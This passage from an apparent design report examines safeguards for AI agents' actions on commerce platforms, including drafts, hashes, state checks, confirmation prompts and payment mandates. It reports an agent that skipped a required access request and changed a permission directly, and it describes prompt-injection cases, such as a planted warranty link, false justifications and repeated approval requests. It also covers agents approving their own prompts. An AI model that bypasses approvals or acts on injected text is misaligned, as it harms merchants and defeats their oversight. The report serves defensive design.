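Pull requests have the same weakness for a different reason. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who approved a change on GitHub used to merge it with her own login. Now she may approve it in one window while an agent holds the credential for merging it, and nothing forces the agent to wait for her approval. The paper recommends giving the credential to a separate program that acts only when it finds a valid approval record. A platform that runs its own drafts can fix this more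 easily by rejecting any release request made with an agent's token.

### OpenPort's draft-first rule

Most platforms offer drafts for a few actions. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes making them the default for every write, meaning every action that changes something. The specification describes a gateway, a server that checks each request agents send to an application. Two of the five authors are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains the protocol with them.

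An agent first queries the gateway for the tools its token permits. Each tool has one of three risk levels. Low covers reading and trivially reversible operations, medium covers writes whose effects should be reversible or bounded, and high covers destructive writes, bulk exports and anything else that could do widespread damage. The application's operator assigns the levels, and assigning the wrong one weakens the protection.

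When the agent requests a write, the gateway first checks the agent's authority. If the agent lacks the scope, breaks a policy or exceeds its rate limit, the gateway rejects the request and logs the refusal but creates no draft, so unauthorized requests don't fill the review queue. If the agent has the authority but can't execute immediately, the gateway saves a draft. If the agent had asked for immediate execution, the reply includes a code for the reason it was refused. Zhu and colleagues also recommend storing a copy of the rules in force at the time of the request, so that a later reviewer can see what the system allowed.

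A draft has one of four statuses: "draft", "confirmed", "canceled" or "failed". There is no "expired" status, so an unreviewed draft can wait indefinitely. An operator approves or rejects each draft through a separate administrative interface, and the agent's credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk write.

In OpenPort, approving a draft triggers its execution, which places the system between draft-only submission and platform-confirmed execution. Drafts can wait for weeks, like an email in a folder, but the operator doesn't send them herself. The operations listed for her are approving and rejecting, not editing, so if an agent drafts a clumsy reply to a customer, she has to let it go out as written or leave the customer without a reply.

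### When a request skips the draft

An operator can let an agent execute some writes immediately for a limited time. For a request *r* from a connected app *a* to use a tool *t*, Zhu and colleagues give this rule, here with slightly simplified notation:

AutoExecAllowed(*r*) = execute ∧ ¬forceDraft ∧ Enabled(*a*, *t*) ∧ (now < expiry(*a*, *t*)) ∧ (AllowList(*a*, *t*) = ∅ ∨ *t* ∈ AllowList(*a*, *t*)) ∧ (risk(*t*) ≠ high ∨ (justification ≠ ∅ ∧ HighRiskGuards(*r*)))

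The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", and ∅ means empty. In words, the request runs at once only if all of these hold:

- The agent asked for execution and did not ask for a draft.
- The operator has enabled immediate execution for this app and tool, and the period has not ended.
- The list of permitted tools is empty or includes this tool.
- The tool isn't high-risk, or else the agent has given a reason and passed the extra checks that the operator configured.

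Suppose a merchant enables immediate refunds until 5 p.m. on the day of a sale. A refund requested at 4:59 runs immediately, and one requested at 5:01 becomes a draft. The gateway also saves a draft record for the 4:59 refund, with its status already set to "confirmed", so that every execution traces back to exactly one stored request.

Under the formula, an empty list of permitted tools removes that restriction instead of blocking everything, which is odd in a protocol that otherwise denies by default. The written reason is also weak protection, because the agent supplies it, and an agent that has obeyed a prompt injection can write a plausible one. For a shop, the larger problem is that the formula doesn't include the amount. A separate policy check can examine the arguments, but it rejects a request that fails instead of turning it into a draft. The operator would therefore need two refund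 tools to execute $40 refunds immediately and draft $400 ones.

### The preflight hash

For a high-risk write, the agent can first ask the gateway what the action would do. The gateway calculates a summary of the impact and returns it with a hash, a short string computed from data in such a way that almost any change in the data gives a different string:

*h* = *H*(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*)))

Here *t* is the tool, *x* is the set of arguments, and *I*(*t*, *x*) is the calculated impact. *C* writes all three in a standard form, so that the order of the fields doesn't affect the result, and *H* computes the hash.

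For example, the agent previews the deletion of one transaction, and the gateway reports that it would affect one record. The agent then sends the real request with the hash from the preview. If the model has since rewritten the request to delete a different transaction, the gateway computes a different hash. If the operator requires a preflight check, the gateway then saves the request as a draft instead of executing it.

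When a person reviews a draft that carries the hash, the hash ties her approval to the exact request and to the impact summary she saw. Under immediate execution, no person reads the summary, and a matching hash proves only that the agent hasn't changed its request since the preview. The hash's value also depends on what the summary includes. For example, "one record deleted" is accurate but inadequate if the record is the only proof of a tax payment.

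### The state check

The hash can match even though the world has changed since the review. Zhu and colleagues therefore define an optional addition, which they call a state witness:

*w* = *H*(*C*(*W*(*t*, *x*)))

*W* returns *w*, a minimal snapshot of the record the action affects, such as its version number. The gateway stores *w* with the draft and recomputes it immediately before execution. If the two values differ, the gateway stops, the agent has to request a new preview, and the operator has to approve again.

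A payment draft whose snapshot covers the invoice but not the supplier would still go through after the shop blocked the supplier. If the snapshot changes with every edit to the invoice, correcting a typo in a note would void the approval. A sensible snapshot for a payment would cover the amount, the payee's account and whether the payment is still due.

### How Zhu and colleagues tested OpenPort

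Zhu and colleagues wrote a small working version of the gateway and tested version 0.1.0 with invented data. All 20 unit tests passed, and 80 malformed requests produced no server errors. They also used another program to confirm that the gateway offered the six required operations and replied in the right format.

The tests cover five of the nine listed properties, including the sequence from draft to approval, and partly cover rate limiting. The remaining three, including the state check and the idempotency keys that stop a retry from acting twice, had no dedicated tests yet. The tests also confirm that the gateway produces a preflight hash, but the three error codes checked in the unit tests don't include the one for a mismatched hash.

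These are conformance tests, which compare software with its specification. They involved no AI agent, no person reviewed a draft, and they didn't compare an application with and without OpenPort. The results therefore give no evidence that draft-first writes reduce harm in practice. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that they do, and they say the small gateway isn't ready for production. It keeps its drafts in memory by default, so a restart would lose them.

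### An invoice cancelled on Tuesday

Suppose an agent drafts a $3,000 payment to a supplier, scheduled for Wednesday. On Monday the merchant confirms that it matches the invoice and releases it. On Tuesday the supplier runs out of stock and cancels the invoice. On Wednesday the bank pays. The merchant reviewed the payment carefully and the log contains a valid approval, but she now has to ask the supplier for her money back.

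Revolut's drafts allow this sequence because, after someone sends a draft with a future date, the payment goes out on that date. *Create a payment draft* describes the reference field as free text that may hold an invoice number. The bank then has the number but no connection to the invoice's status.

Most of the checks described so far would let the payment through on Wednesday:

| Check just before execution | What it compares | Result |
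|---|---|---|
| Scopes and caps | The token and the amount with the limits | The payment runs |
| Preflight hash | The request and its impact with those shown on Monday | The payment runs, unless the impact includes the invoice's status |
| Approval record, as in *Guarded Commits* | The request, policy version and steps taken with those approved | The payment runs |
| State check that covers the invoice | The invoice on Wednesday with the invoice on Monday | The payment stops |
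| Approval that expires after 15 minutes | The age of the approval | The payment stops |

The approval record guards against a different failure. It provides the proof Bindschaedler and colleagues want that the action is the one the person approved. The 15-minute limit comes from the example in the UT Austin lecture. It would stop the mistaken payment, but also every correct payment scheduled for another day. The lecture combines the limit with a fresh check of the conditions just before execution. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly advises laboratories to tie each approval to a target, a change and the conditions under which it is valid, and to check them again before acting.

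Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built this kind of check into EffectMatch, a program that supervises an agent's changes to databases and online services. In their example, a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution, so blocking the vendor invalidates the approval. The program also compares the result with what the person approved. If marking the invoice as paid sets off an automatic notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch cancels both changes before they become permanent.

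Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 simulated shopping, support and travel tasks, adding faults such as missing, duplicated or altered changes. EffectMatch blocked all 117 runs whose result differed from the approved one and accepted all 36 runs without a fault. The researchers had worked out the correct results in advance, which takes effort for each kind of action. The test did not measure how often approvals go out of date in real businesses. EffectMatch also can't cancel a payment once an outside bank has made it, so for payments the check beforehand matters most.

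That check needs access to the invoice, which may be in the merchant's accounting software while the payment waits at the bank. The accounting software could hold the payment and send it to the bank only on Wednesday, after checking the invoice. Or the cancellation could trigger a request to stop the payment. Under Revolut's scopes, an agent with `WRITE` can delete a draft, but after the merchant has sent it, cancelling the transaction requires `PAY`, which would also let the agent start payments. A separate scope for cancelling would fit this tier better, because a wrong cancellation can make a payment late but can't send money to a thief.

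### Drafts that pile up

If an agent writes 60 replies a day and the merchant reviews 40, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a month, 600 drafts are waiting. If she reviews the oldest first, a new draft waits 15 days, and a customer who reported a broken mug will have complained again by then. Deleting drafts after a week would keep the queue shorter, but a third of them would eventually be deleted unread.

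Rate limits do little to stop an agent from piling up drafts. The OpenPort test gateway accepts 240 requests a minute from one key at one IP address, so an agent stuck in a loop could leave 14,400 drafts in an hour. A cap on open drafts works better. If the platform refuses new drafts while 50 are waiting, the agent can detect the backlog and tell the merchant. The platform should also show the most urgent drafts first, using its own data rather than the agent's description to judge urgency, since an agent may mark everything as urgent.

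### Planted text

A human reviewer can approve a draft that contains an attacker's text. Suppose someone posts a fake review on a shop's product page that says "register your warranty here" and gives a link. The agent reads the page to answer customers' questions and puts the link in its drafts. The merchant checks the tone and the facts she knows, assumes the link belongs to the manufacturer, and approves the drafts. Her customers then receive the link from the shop's real address, which makes it more convincing than if the attacker had sent it directly.

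Zhu and colleagues call human review the primary defence against actions caused by prompt injection, and state that OpenPort doesn't prevent the injection itself. Review works well when a draft's purpose is plainly wrong, such as a request to delete all orders, but much less well when one detail in a reasonable text is false. The platform can help by highlighting details the reviewer is likely to skip, such as links to sites the shop has never mentioned, bank details that differ from its records, and recipients from outside the conversation. It should take these details from the draft itself, because the same injection can also shape the agent's summary.

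### Release without a person

Some teams save time with rules that release certain drafts automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues discuss a rule that merges a pull request if it changes only documentation and passes the automated tests. This turns draft-only submission into limited execution for those requests. That may be reasonable, but the team should then set its limits as if no person will review the changes. Documentation isn't always harmless, since it may contain commands that readers paste into their own computers.

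They would require each such rule to state which cases it covers, what its checks test, which failures they miss and how to undo a mistake. A history of reviewers agreeing with the agent isn't enough. They reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In the translation cases, they used the records to trace added disagreement with the original human decisions to a single rule that skipped review. The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the rule caused errors, but without the records they would not have known which rule to examine.

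A system can also reuse an earlier approval for an identical case. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only when every detail relevant to the decision matches exactly. Reuse may suit a translated sentence that appears in two documents, but it is dangerous for payments, because a second identical payment may be an unintended duplicate.

The riskiest rule is to send a draft automatically if nobody objects in time. The UT Austin lecture advises against ever treating an operator's absence as permission. For the merchant who can review only 40 of her agent's 60 daily replies, a 24-hour timer would clear the backlog by sending the other 20 unread.

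## Platform-confirmed execution

When an agent requests a 5,000-dollar payment to a supplier, the platform holds the request until the merchant approves or declines it. Unlike a draft, the payment gives her nothing to edit. This step protects her only if the agent can't write the confirmation prompt or respond to it.

### From request to record

When the agent requests the payment, the platform goes through six steps:

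1. It checks the token, the scopes and the caps, so that it never asks the merchant about a payment the agent had no right to request.
2. It stores the whole request, including the payee's account number, and returns a "pending" notice with an ID.
3. It writes a description from the stored request and shows it to the merchant.
4. It receives her answer by a route that the agent can't use.
5. If she approves, it repeats any check whose result may have changed, executes the stored request once, and marks the approval as used.
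6. It records the request, the description she saw, her answer and the outcome.

The platform executes its stored copy, so anything the agent sends after step 2 is a new request that needs a new approval.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a guest article by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a similar sequence in which an invented employee, Emily, asks her company's assistant for access to a dashboard. When she confirms the request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The dashboard's designated approver then has to agree. Next, a separate service checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. It then makes the change using the details in the record, not information from the agent.

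The agent then checks whether Emily can open the dashboard, because a missing licence could still block her. A shop's agent also needs to check that an approved payment went through, because it can still fail for lack of funds.

Vuppala based the example on a real test. A tester told an agent that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, and the agent skipped the access request and tried to change the permission directly. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to change the permission. A platform therefore has to guard every way of getting the same result. If "send payment" waits for approval but "upload payment file" doesn't, an agent trying to finish its task may well try the upload.

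A crash can also break the rule that each approval works only once. If a server pays but crashes before it marks the approval as used, a retry pays again, according to *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026), an individual's internet draft that proposes a final check on payments. Das recommends marking the approval as used and the payment as pending before paying, then marking the payment as complete afterward. After a crash, the server reads this record before it does anything else.

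The request and the approval need separate time limits. The request can stay open for two days while the merchant is travelling, provided the invoice isn't due sooner. If she never answers, the request lapses, and the platform should notify the agent. Once she approves, the approval should expire quickly, because circumstances may change before the payment is made. In Das's sample data, the authority to pay expires after ten seconds.

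### Who writes the prompt

If the agent writes the confirmation prompt, the prompt may not match the request. For example, it could read "Pay Miller Ceramics for April's mugs" while the request contains a stranger's account number. A prompt injection or an ordinary mistake could cause this. Once the merchant approved the prompt, the platform would execute the request. The platform can prevent the mismatch by generating the prompt from the request it is about to run.

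*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an internet draft and individual proposal, describes a signed record of a person's approval. It requires the software that shows the approval prompt to build it from the exact action the person will sign, not from a separately supplied description.

The platform doesn't know why the agent wants to make the payment, so Schrock lets the agent attach a reason of up to 280 characters and a category, such as "magnitude" or "novelty". The approver's signature proves that this statement was part of what she signed, but not that it is true. A hijacked agent could falsely write that the supplier will stop deliveries tonight. The platform should therefore put the agent's reason below its own description and label it as the agent's.

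The platform's own description can mislead too, if someone has tampered with the data behind it. In the earlier example of the replaced bank details, the prompt should have shown the merchant that the agent had changed the account number a week before. Banks can also compare the payee's name with the name on the account. According to The Paypers, providers in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025.

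### A button the agent can press

A prompt in the merchant's browser does not stop an agent that operates the same browser, because the agent can click "Approve". Similarly, a confirmation link sent by email fails if the agent reads her email, and a code sent by text message fails if the agent runs on her phone.

Vuppala thinks a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests but wants riskier ones to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey. A passkey is a secret key kept on the user's device or in a password manager. The platform sends a one-time challenge, the user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. An agent can click the button that starts this process, but it cannot supply a fingerprint. A PIN is weaker because an agent that knew it might be able to type it.

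A passkey shows that the merchant was present, but not that she saw the right payment. The device's own prompt usually shows little more than the website's name, so she relies on the web page for the amount and payee. If software in her browser has altered the page, she can approve the wrong payment with her own fingerprint.

A second device helps because it can display the payment. *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, a page from OneSpan, which sells such systems, describes one version. The customer opens a notification on her phone, the banking app shows her the transaction, and she authenticates with a fingerprint or face scan. The phone then calculates a code from the transaction data and sends it to the bank. An agent that controls only her laptop cannot change what the phone displays. The protection is weaker if the agent also operates the phone, although the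 agent still lacks her fingerprint.

Companies have begun to sell this kind of approval for agents. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that Hypr's AgentPass asks a human supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. Proof's x401 protocol uses biometric authorization and produces signed evidence of what the person approved, but the agent presents the action to the user. A buyer should check whether the text in the final approval window comes from the agent or from the service that will carry out the action. The article relays the vendors' descriptions and includes no test results.

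### How phone agents answer permission prompts

The August 2026 study *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* measured what agents do when a prompt appears on a screen they control. The researchers gave four models 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, such as setting an alarm or adding a calendar event. At the third step of each task, they replaced the screen with an invented permission request. Each model ran every task once at each of four levels, for a total of 1,072 trials.

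At the first level, the task needed the permission, as when a clock app asked to send notifications so that the alarm could alert the user. The other levels covered permissions that were only a convenience, had little to do with the task, or carried a serious privacy risk, such as microphone access so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. For these, the correct response was to refuse or leave the decision to the user. Three outside experts rated the requests without seeing the researchers' labels, and their allow-or-refuse judgements agreed in 96 percent of pairwise comparisons.

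The agents' basic instructions did not mention permissions. In a second condition, the researchers added a checklist that told the agent to refuse anything not strictly necessary. The table shows how often each model tapped "Allow":

| Model | Necessary requests | Unnecessary requests | Necessary, with checklist | Unnecessary, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69% | 32% | 0% |
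| Qwen3-VL | 96% | 56% | 53% | 2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% | 27% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 26% | 16% | 0% |

The checklist almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but the agents also refused most of the necessary ones. A milder instruction, to ask whether the current task required the permission, worked better for some models. With it, Gemini's unnecessary grants fell to 23 percent while it still allowed 94 percent of necessary requests. For GPT-5, the same instruction cut unnecessary grants to 3 percent but also roughly halved the necessary ones. In a small extra test, some combinations of model and instruction made almost no mistakes, but no instruction worked well for every model.

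The researchers also showed agents the same request during two different tasks, changing nothing else. In the request, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts so that she could share playlists. The agents allowed it in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. In another experiment, the agents worked on a calendar task and saw the same request under either the calendar app's name or a music app's name. They allowed it in 26 of 32 trials under the calendar app's name and in none of 32 under the music app's name.

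Most conditions had only 8 to 14 trials per model. The study used one agent framework and made-up pop-ups, and all four models are older than the best now available. It also tested phone permissions, not payments. But the models allowed 68 to 100 percent of the requests that their tasks needed, and an agent that has just requested a payment will probably treat the platform's "Confirm payment?" as a necessary step. A better model might refuse more of the wrong requests, but its tap would still not show that the merchant had agreed.

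The researchers suggest separating the agent that does the task from whatever approves permissions. Their test on eight calendar tasks shows that using another model as the approver isn't easy. Given a separate verification instruction, the model refused all the unnecessary requests but also 28 of the 32 necessary ones.

### Tying an approval to one payment

Even a genuine approval is dangerous if someone can reuse it for a different action. Barclaycard's *Dynamic linking* describes a fraudster who intercepts a 100-pound payment and changes it to 1,000 pounds for another recipient. Article 5 of the EU regulation on payment security, which the UK publishes under the heading *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, addresses this. The payment firm must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer's authentication then produces a code specific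 to both, and changing either invalidates it. The firm must also protect the information the payer sees from tampering, such as an altered web page.

The rule lets firms choose the technology. They may use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. Read literally, this rule would let an agent change how the total is split after approval. If a merchant approves 9,000 dollars for twelve suppliers and an agent then moves 2,000 dollars from one supplier's share to another's, the code could still be valid because the total and the list of payees are unchanged. A payer also can't practically look at every payee in a large batch, according to a question submitted to the EBA. A platform that lets agents submit batches could prevent changes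 to the split by tying the approval to the payee and amount on each line.

The rule is in force, and the Council of the EU's (2026) text of the new Payment Services Regulation keeps fines for breaches of the strong customer authentication requirements. The maximum fine for a company must be at least 10 percent of its annual turnover.

The EU rule covers only payments. For other actions, a platform can use Rich Authorization Requests, which extend OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens. The agent's software sends a structured description of the action, such as a payment of 5,000 dollars to a certain account, instead of requesting a broad scope like "payments". The server that issues tokens can show these details to the account holder and attach them to the token. The same format could describe permission to view a single dashboard, as in Emily's case.

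The extension has been a published internet standard, RFC 9396, since 2023. It specifies how software requests detailed permission, but the platform still has to enforce the details and reject a second use of the same permission. Schrock objects that it doesn't produce a named person's signature that an outsider could check later. The lack of a signature matters more in a dispute between a merchant and her bank than in running a shop day to day.

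Shopping agents have a third approach, the signed mandate. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then prepares two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and asks for the buyer's approval through a "Trusted Surface". The protocol's glossary defines this as a secure, non-agent interface that shows the buyer what she is authorizing. The signed mandates can serve as evidence if someone later disputes the purchase.

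UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) describes an extension that adds the mandates to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkouts. The purchase mandate contains the full checkout, including the merchant's signature, so the buyer's side signs the merchant's exact terms. If the agent swapped a 20-dollar mug for an 800-dollar sofa after the buyer approved, the buyer's signature would no longer match the checkout. Once both sides have activated the extension, the merchant must refuse to complete a checkout without a mandate.

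AP2 can leave the approval under the control of the agent's maker. The Trusted Surface can be external, or it can be internal under what the protocol calls the Trusted Agent Provider model. With an internal surface, the merchant relies on the maker to keep the approval screen separate from the agent. This arrangement is closer to a confirmation in an assistant's own window than to a prompt from the platform.

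AP2 is still under development. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April 2026 that a working group would develop it alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 added purchases that an agent makes while the user is absent, on instructions the user has authorized in advance. These purchases belong to the limited execution tier of the five-tier scheme because nobody approves the individual payment.

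The methods tie the approval to different details:

| Method | What the approval covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU payment rule | Amount and payee | In force, with an update due |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Whatever details the request contains | Published standard |
| AP2 mandates | A full checkout and the payment for it | Version 0.2, in development |
| Schrock's receipts | Every detail of one action, plus the policy in force | Individual proposal, expires in February 2027 |
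| Das's payment check | Amount, currency, payee, payment network and purpose | Individual proposal, expires in February 2027 |

Anyone can submit an internet draft, and neither Schrock's nor Das's is a published standard. They are useful mainly for the failures they list. In one of Das's examples, someone reuses an approval for a transfer within one bank to send the money over an outside instant-payment network, where it is much harder to recover. The EU rule wouldn't necessarily block this if the amount and payee stayed the same.

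Whichever method the platform uses, it has to write values in one standard form, as with preflight hashes, or "150" and "150.00" will look like different amounts.

### Do people read what they approve?

None of these methods makes the merchant read the prompt. Schrock says that a valid receipt doesn't prove the approver understood what she signed.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a merchant isn't reading the prompts. If 1 percent of an agent's requests are wrong, a merchant who catches every error will approve 99 percent of the requests, and one who never reads the prompts will approve 100 percent, a difference of five answers over 500 prompts. To measure attention, a platform would have to know which requests were wrong. It could, for example, mix in a few harmless test requests with a false amount and count how many the merchant rejects. It should tell the merchant about this beforehand,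 and the test requests must never execute.

Research on older prompts gives reason for concern. *"Allow" to Achieve* cites work showing that people routinely granted more phone permissions than necessary because of habit, poor understanding and trust in familiar apps. It also cites a 2013 field study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt as evidence of warning fatigue, but that study's results, from more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, were more mixed. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption.

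People evidently don't ignore every warning, so the kind of prompt and the situation matter. The browser study observed ordinary use without assigning people to see more or fewer warnings, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from differences between the warnings. Browser warnings also interrupt something the user wanted to do, whereas an agent's request comes from software she has asked to help her, so she may be more inclined to trust it.

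These findings support a serious objection to the whole tier, that frequent prompts train people to approve. If the merchant approves 80 requests a day without looking, confirmation still delays each action but does little to protect her. The platform also gains a record of her approvals, which makes her look responsible for whatever happened.

The usual reply is to keep confirmation for rare and serious actions. The earlier example of 500 small refunds and two supplier transfers a month shows why this can work. Suppose mistakes in each group cost the merchant an average of 100 dollars a month. If she confirms only the transfers and catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, she saves 90 dollars a month for about a minute's work. If she has to answer all 502 prompts and therefore catches only 30 percent of the mistakes in each group, she saves 60 dollars a month and spends more than four hours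 on it.

The two catch rates are guesses, but the comparison doesn't depend on them much. If she were prompted for everything, she would have to catch more than 45 percent of all mistakes to match the saving from the transfers alone, even without counting her time. Extra prompts do harm if they make her miss the important one.

Making prompts rare doesn't fully solve the problem. At two transfers a month and an error rate of 1 percent, the merchant will on average approve correct payments for about four years before she meets a wrong one, which is plenty of time to form a habit. It would help if the prompt looked different for unusual payments, such as the first to a new account or one three times the normal amount. For large sums, the platform could also ask her to type the amount or pick the payee from a list, although this takes longer and she may learn to do it without thinking.

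Repeated requests can also wear people down. If the merchant declines a request, the agent might ask again, and a hijacked agent could ask fifty times during the night until she taps "Approve" to stop the requests. After a refusal, the platform should block the same request for a day unless she reopens it herself.

### Checks by staff and fraud systems

The platform can also check a payment itself, with fraud-detection software or trained staff. The merchant knows whether she ordered 250 mugs and what price she agreed to, but the platform's records can show things she has no way to find out, such as that the account being paid was opened last week and has received money from forty other shops.

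A platform can use fraud software to choose which payments to ask the account holder about. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 supplier payments are fraudulent, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 80 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags are correct. If the platform blocked every flagged payment, it would anger many honest customers. If it instead asks the account holder to confirm only flagged payments, a merchant who makes 24 payments a year will see a prompt about once in four years, and she will have good reason to read it.

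But the filter passes 20 frauds without a confirmation prompt. It would also pass most of an agent's honest mistakes, because paying a regular supplier for an invoice the merchant has already settled looks like ordinary business. Fraud software wasn't built to find this kind of error. That is a good reason to ask the merchant to confirm every large payment and to use the software's findings to improve the prompt. For example, the prompt could include "No shop on this platform has paid this account before," which the merchant can act on.

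Staff can investigate further than software can, but they cost money. If each of the 1,079 flagged payments takes ten minutes to review at 24 dollars an hour, the review costs about 4,300 dollars. If each fraud involves 5,000 dollars, staff who catch all 80 prevent 400,000 dollars in losses. If each involves a 40-dollar refund, they prevent only 3,200 dollars, less than the review costs. Staff review also delays honest payments and lets strangers see the merchant's business.

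A check by the platform matters most when the merchant has been deceived. A fraudster who phones her pretending to be her bank can persuade her to approve the payment on the right device, with the right amount and payee on the screen. Her approval would be valid under every method described so far.

Under the agreed text of the pending EU regulation, a consumer's payment provider must refund her in full if a fraudster impersonated that provider and she promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police, according to The Paypers. The refund does not cover investment or romance scams. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that a grossly negligent consumer loses the right to a refund, and that providers will have to exchange information about suspected fraud. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that providers without robust fraud prevention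 will have to cover customers' losses in full. The impersonation refund does not cover businesses such as the merchant's shop.

Requiring both checks for large payments catches more bad payments than either alone. If the software misses 20 percent of bad payments and the merchant independently misses 40 percent, both will miss 8 percent. Their errors probably aren't independent, because a forged invoice from a familiar supplier can fool both. The platform also needs a rule for when the checks disagree. If the merchant approves a payment that the software still flags, the platform could hold the money for a day and have someone call her on a number that was in her account before the agent connected.

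## Actions closed to agents, and who decides

A confirmation prompt protects the merchant only if it reaches her. An agent that could replace her phone number or passkey could send every later prompt to someone else, so a platform may close such actions to agents. But a platform can also close actions to protect its advertising income or its own assistant, and agent makers dispute that it should make the final decision.

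### Which actions to close

The decision procedure described earlier closes any action that could hand over control of the account or loosen the agent's limits. Zhang and Xu would instead let agents request account recovery, changes to security settings and legally binding submissions, as long as the user gives an additional confirmation. Whether this confirmation is enough depends on the action.

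Suppose an agent asks to change the merchant's password, and she has to approve the change with her existing passkey. The agent can't make the change alone, but if she approves without reading the request, a thief could take over the account and approve payments himself. The platform can reduce this risk by delaying the change for three days and notifying her old phone number and email address. With that delay, the platform could reasonably let agents request password changes with the merchant's confirmation, instead of closing the action to them.

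Merchants gain little from letting an agent make rare changes, such as switching a payout account. If a merchant changes her payout account once every three years and needs five minutes to do it by hand, an agent saves her 2 dollars of time per change, at 24 dollars an hour. If a wrong change would divert 5,000 dollars before she noticed, the saving is worth the risk only if fewer than one in 2,500 approved changes is wrong.

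The case for closing account recovery to agents is stronger, because an additional confirmation can't help when the merchant has lost the phone or password she would use to give it. The platform has to establish who she is by other means, such as questions about past orders, and an agent that reads her email could answer many of those questions.

An identity check is meant to show that a particular person is present. If an agent passes a face scan for the merchant, the check has failed, even if she asked the agent to do it. The agent can still collect her documents and fill in her address, so the platform needs to close only the step that proves her identity.

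Legal declarations rarely need to be closed to agents entirely. The law lets accountants file tax returns for their clients, but a court can fine an accountant for lying, which it can't do to software. Draft-only submission solves this problem because the agent prepares the return and a person who can be held responsible signs it. Only a few declarations, such as sworn statements, require the person making them to appear in person.

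Closing an action to agents also burdens people who depend on an agent. A merchant who can't see the screen or use a mouse may be unable to change her password without one. A platform that closes this action to agents should offer her another way to do it, such as a call with trained staff.

### From the API to the screen

Closing an action in the API doesn't close it on the website. If the API blocks supplier payments, an agent that can also operate the screen may open the payment page in the merchant's browser and fill in the form. Unless the platform can tell the agent's clicks from the merchant's own, it can't cap the payment or hold it as a draft. The platform could try to block all software that operates its pages, but that may also exclude people who use accessibility tools.

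Closing an action can therefore be less safe than asking for confirmation. Suppose 1,000 merchants' agents each make two supplier payments a month, and 1 percent of the payments, or 20 a month, are wrong. If the platform asks for confirmation and the merchants catch 90 percent of the mistakes, 2 wrong payments go through. If the platform instead closes the action in the API, some merchants may let their agents pay through the website. If more than one in ten do, more than 2 wrong payments go through, even if everyone else pays by hand without mistakes.

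A platform can avoid this problem by protecting the action itself, on the website as well as in the API. If changing recovery details always requires the merchant's passkey, it matters much less which software makes the request. This suits a handful of rare actions, because requiring a passkey for every product edit would annoy human customers.

### The Doubao phone and WeChat

In late 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released an engineering prototype of a phone whose Doubao assistant could operate the screen and carry out tasks across apps. The messaging and payment app WeChat, the shopping app Taobao and several banking apps soon put up barriers, according to 黄's article *微信给AI手机留了一道门* on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. Users found that WeChat closed unexpectedly or would not let them log in when the assistant tried to operate it. A person at WeChat told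 the site that the phone might have triggered existing security controls.

WeChat has since opened a narrow official route to other companies' assistants. On June 4, 2026, customer service at Tencent, which owns WeChat, confirmed that WeChat was working with Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and other phone makers, according to the Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) news flash *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能*. A user can ask the phone's assistant to start a WeChat call or send a message to a chosen contact. The assistant passes the instruction to WeChat, which carries it out and returns the result, under what Tencent calls a double-authorization mechanism. Honor phones supported the feature first. Chang (2026), in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, described the change as a reversal of WeChat's earlier reluctance to open up.

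WeChat had offered phone makers something similar before, but it largely stopped working in late 2025 because of a dispute over permissions, according to Sing Tao Headline's *微信据报与华为及小米等手机商合作 推Agent-to-Agent助手能力* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *騰訊攜手機業升級AI功能 外界推測為自研智慧助理鋪路*, a Taiwanese report, explains that WeChat had asked the phone makers for users' raw voice recordings and voiceprints, and they had refused. A person familiar with the matter said WeChat had now given way.

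The new route comes closest to limited execution: outside assistants can make calls and send messages, but most other actions are still closed to them. WeChat also controls each action, whereas an agent that operates the screen can try anything the user can. Tencent's customer service did not name ByteDance among the partners.

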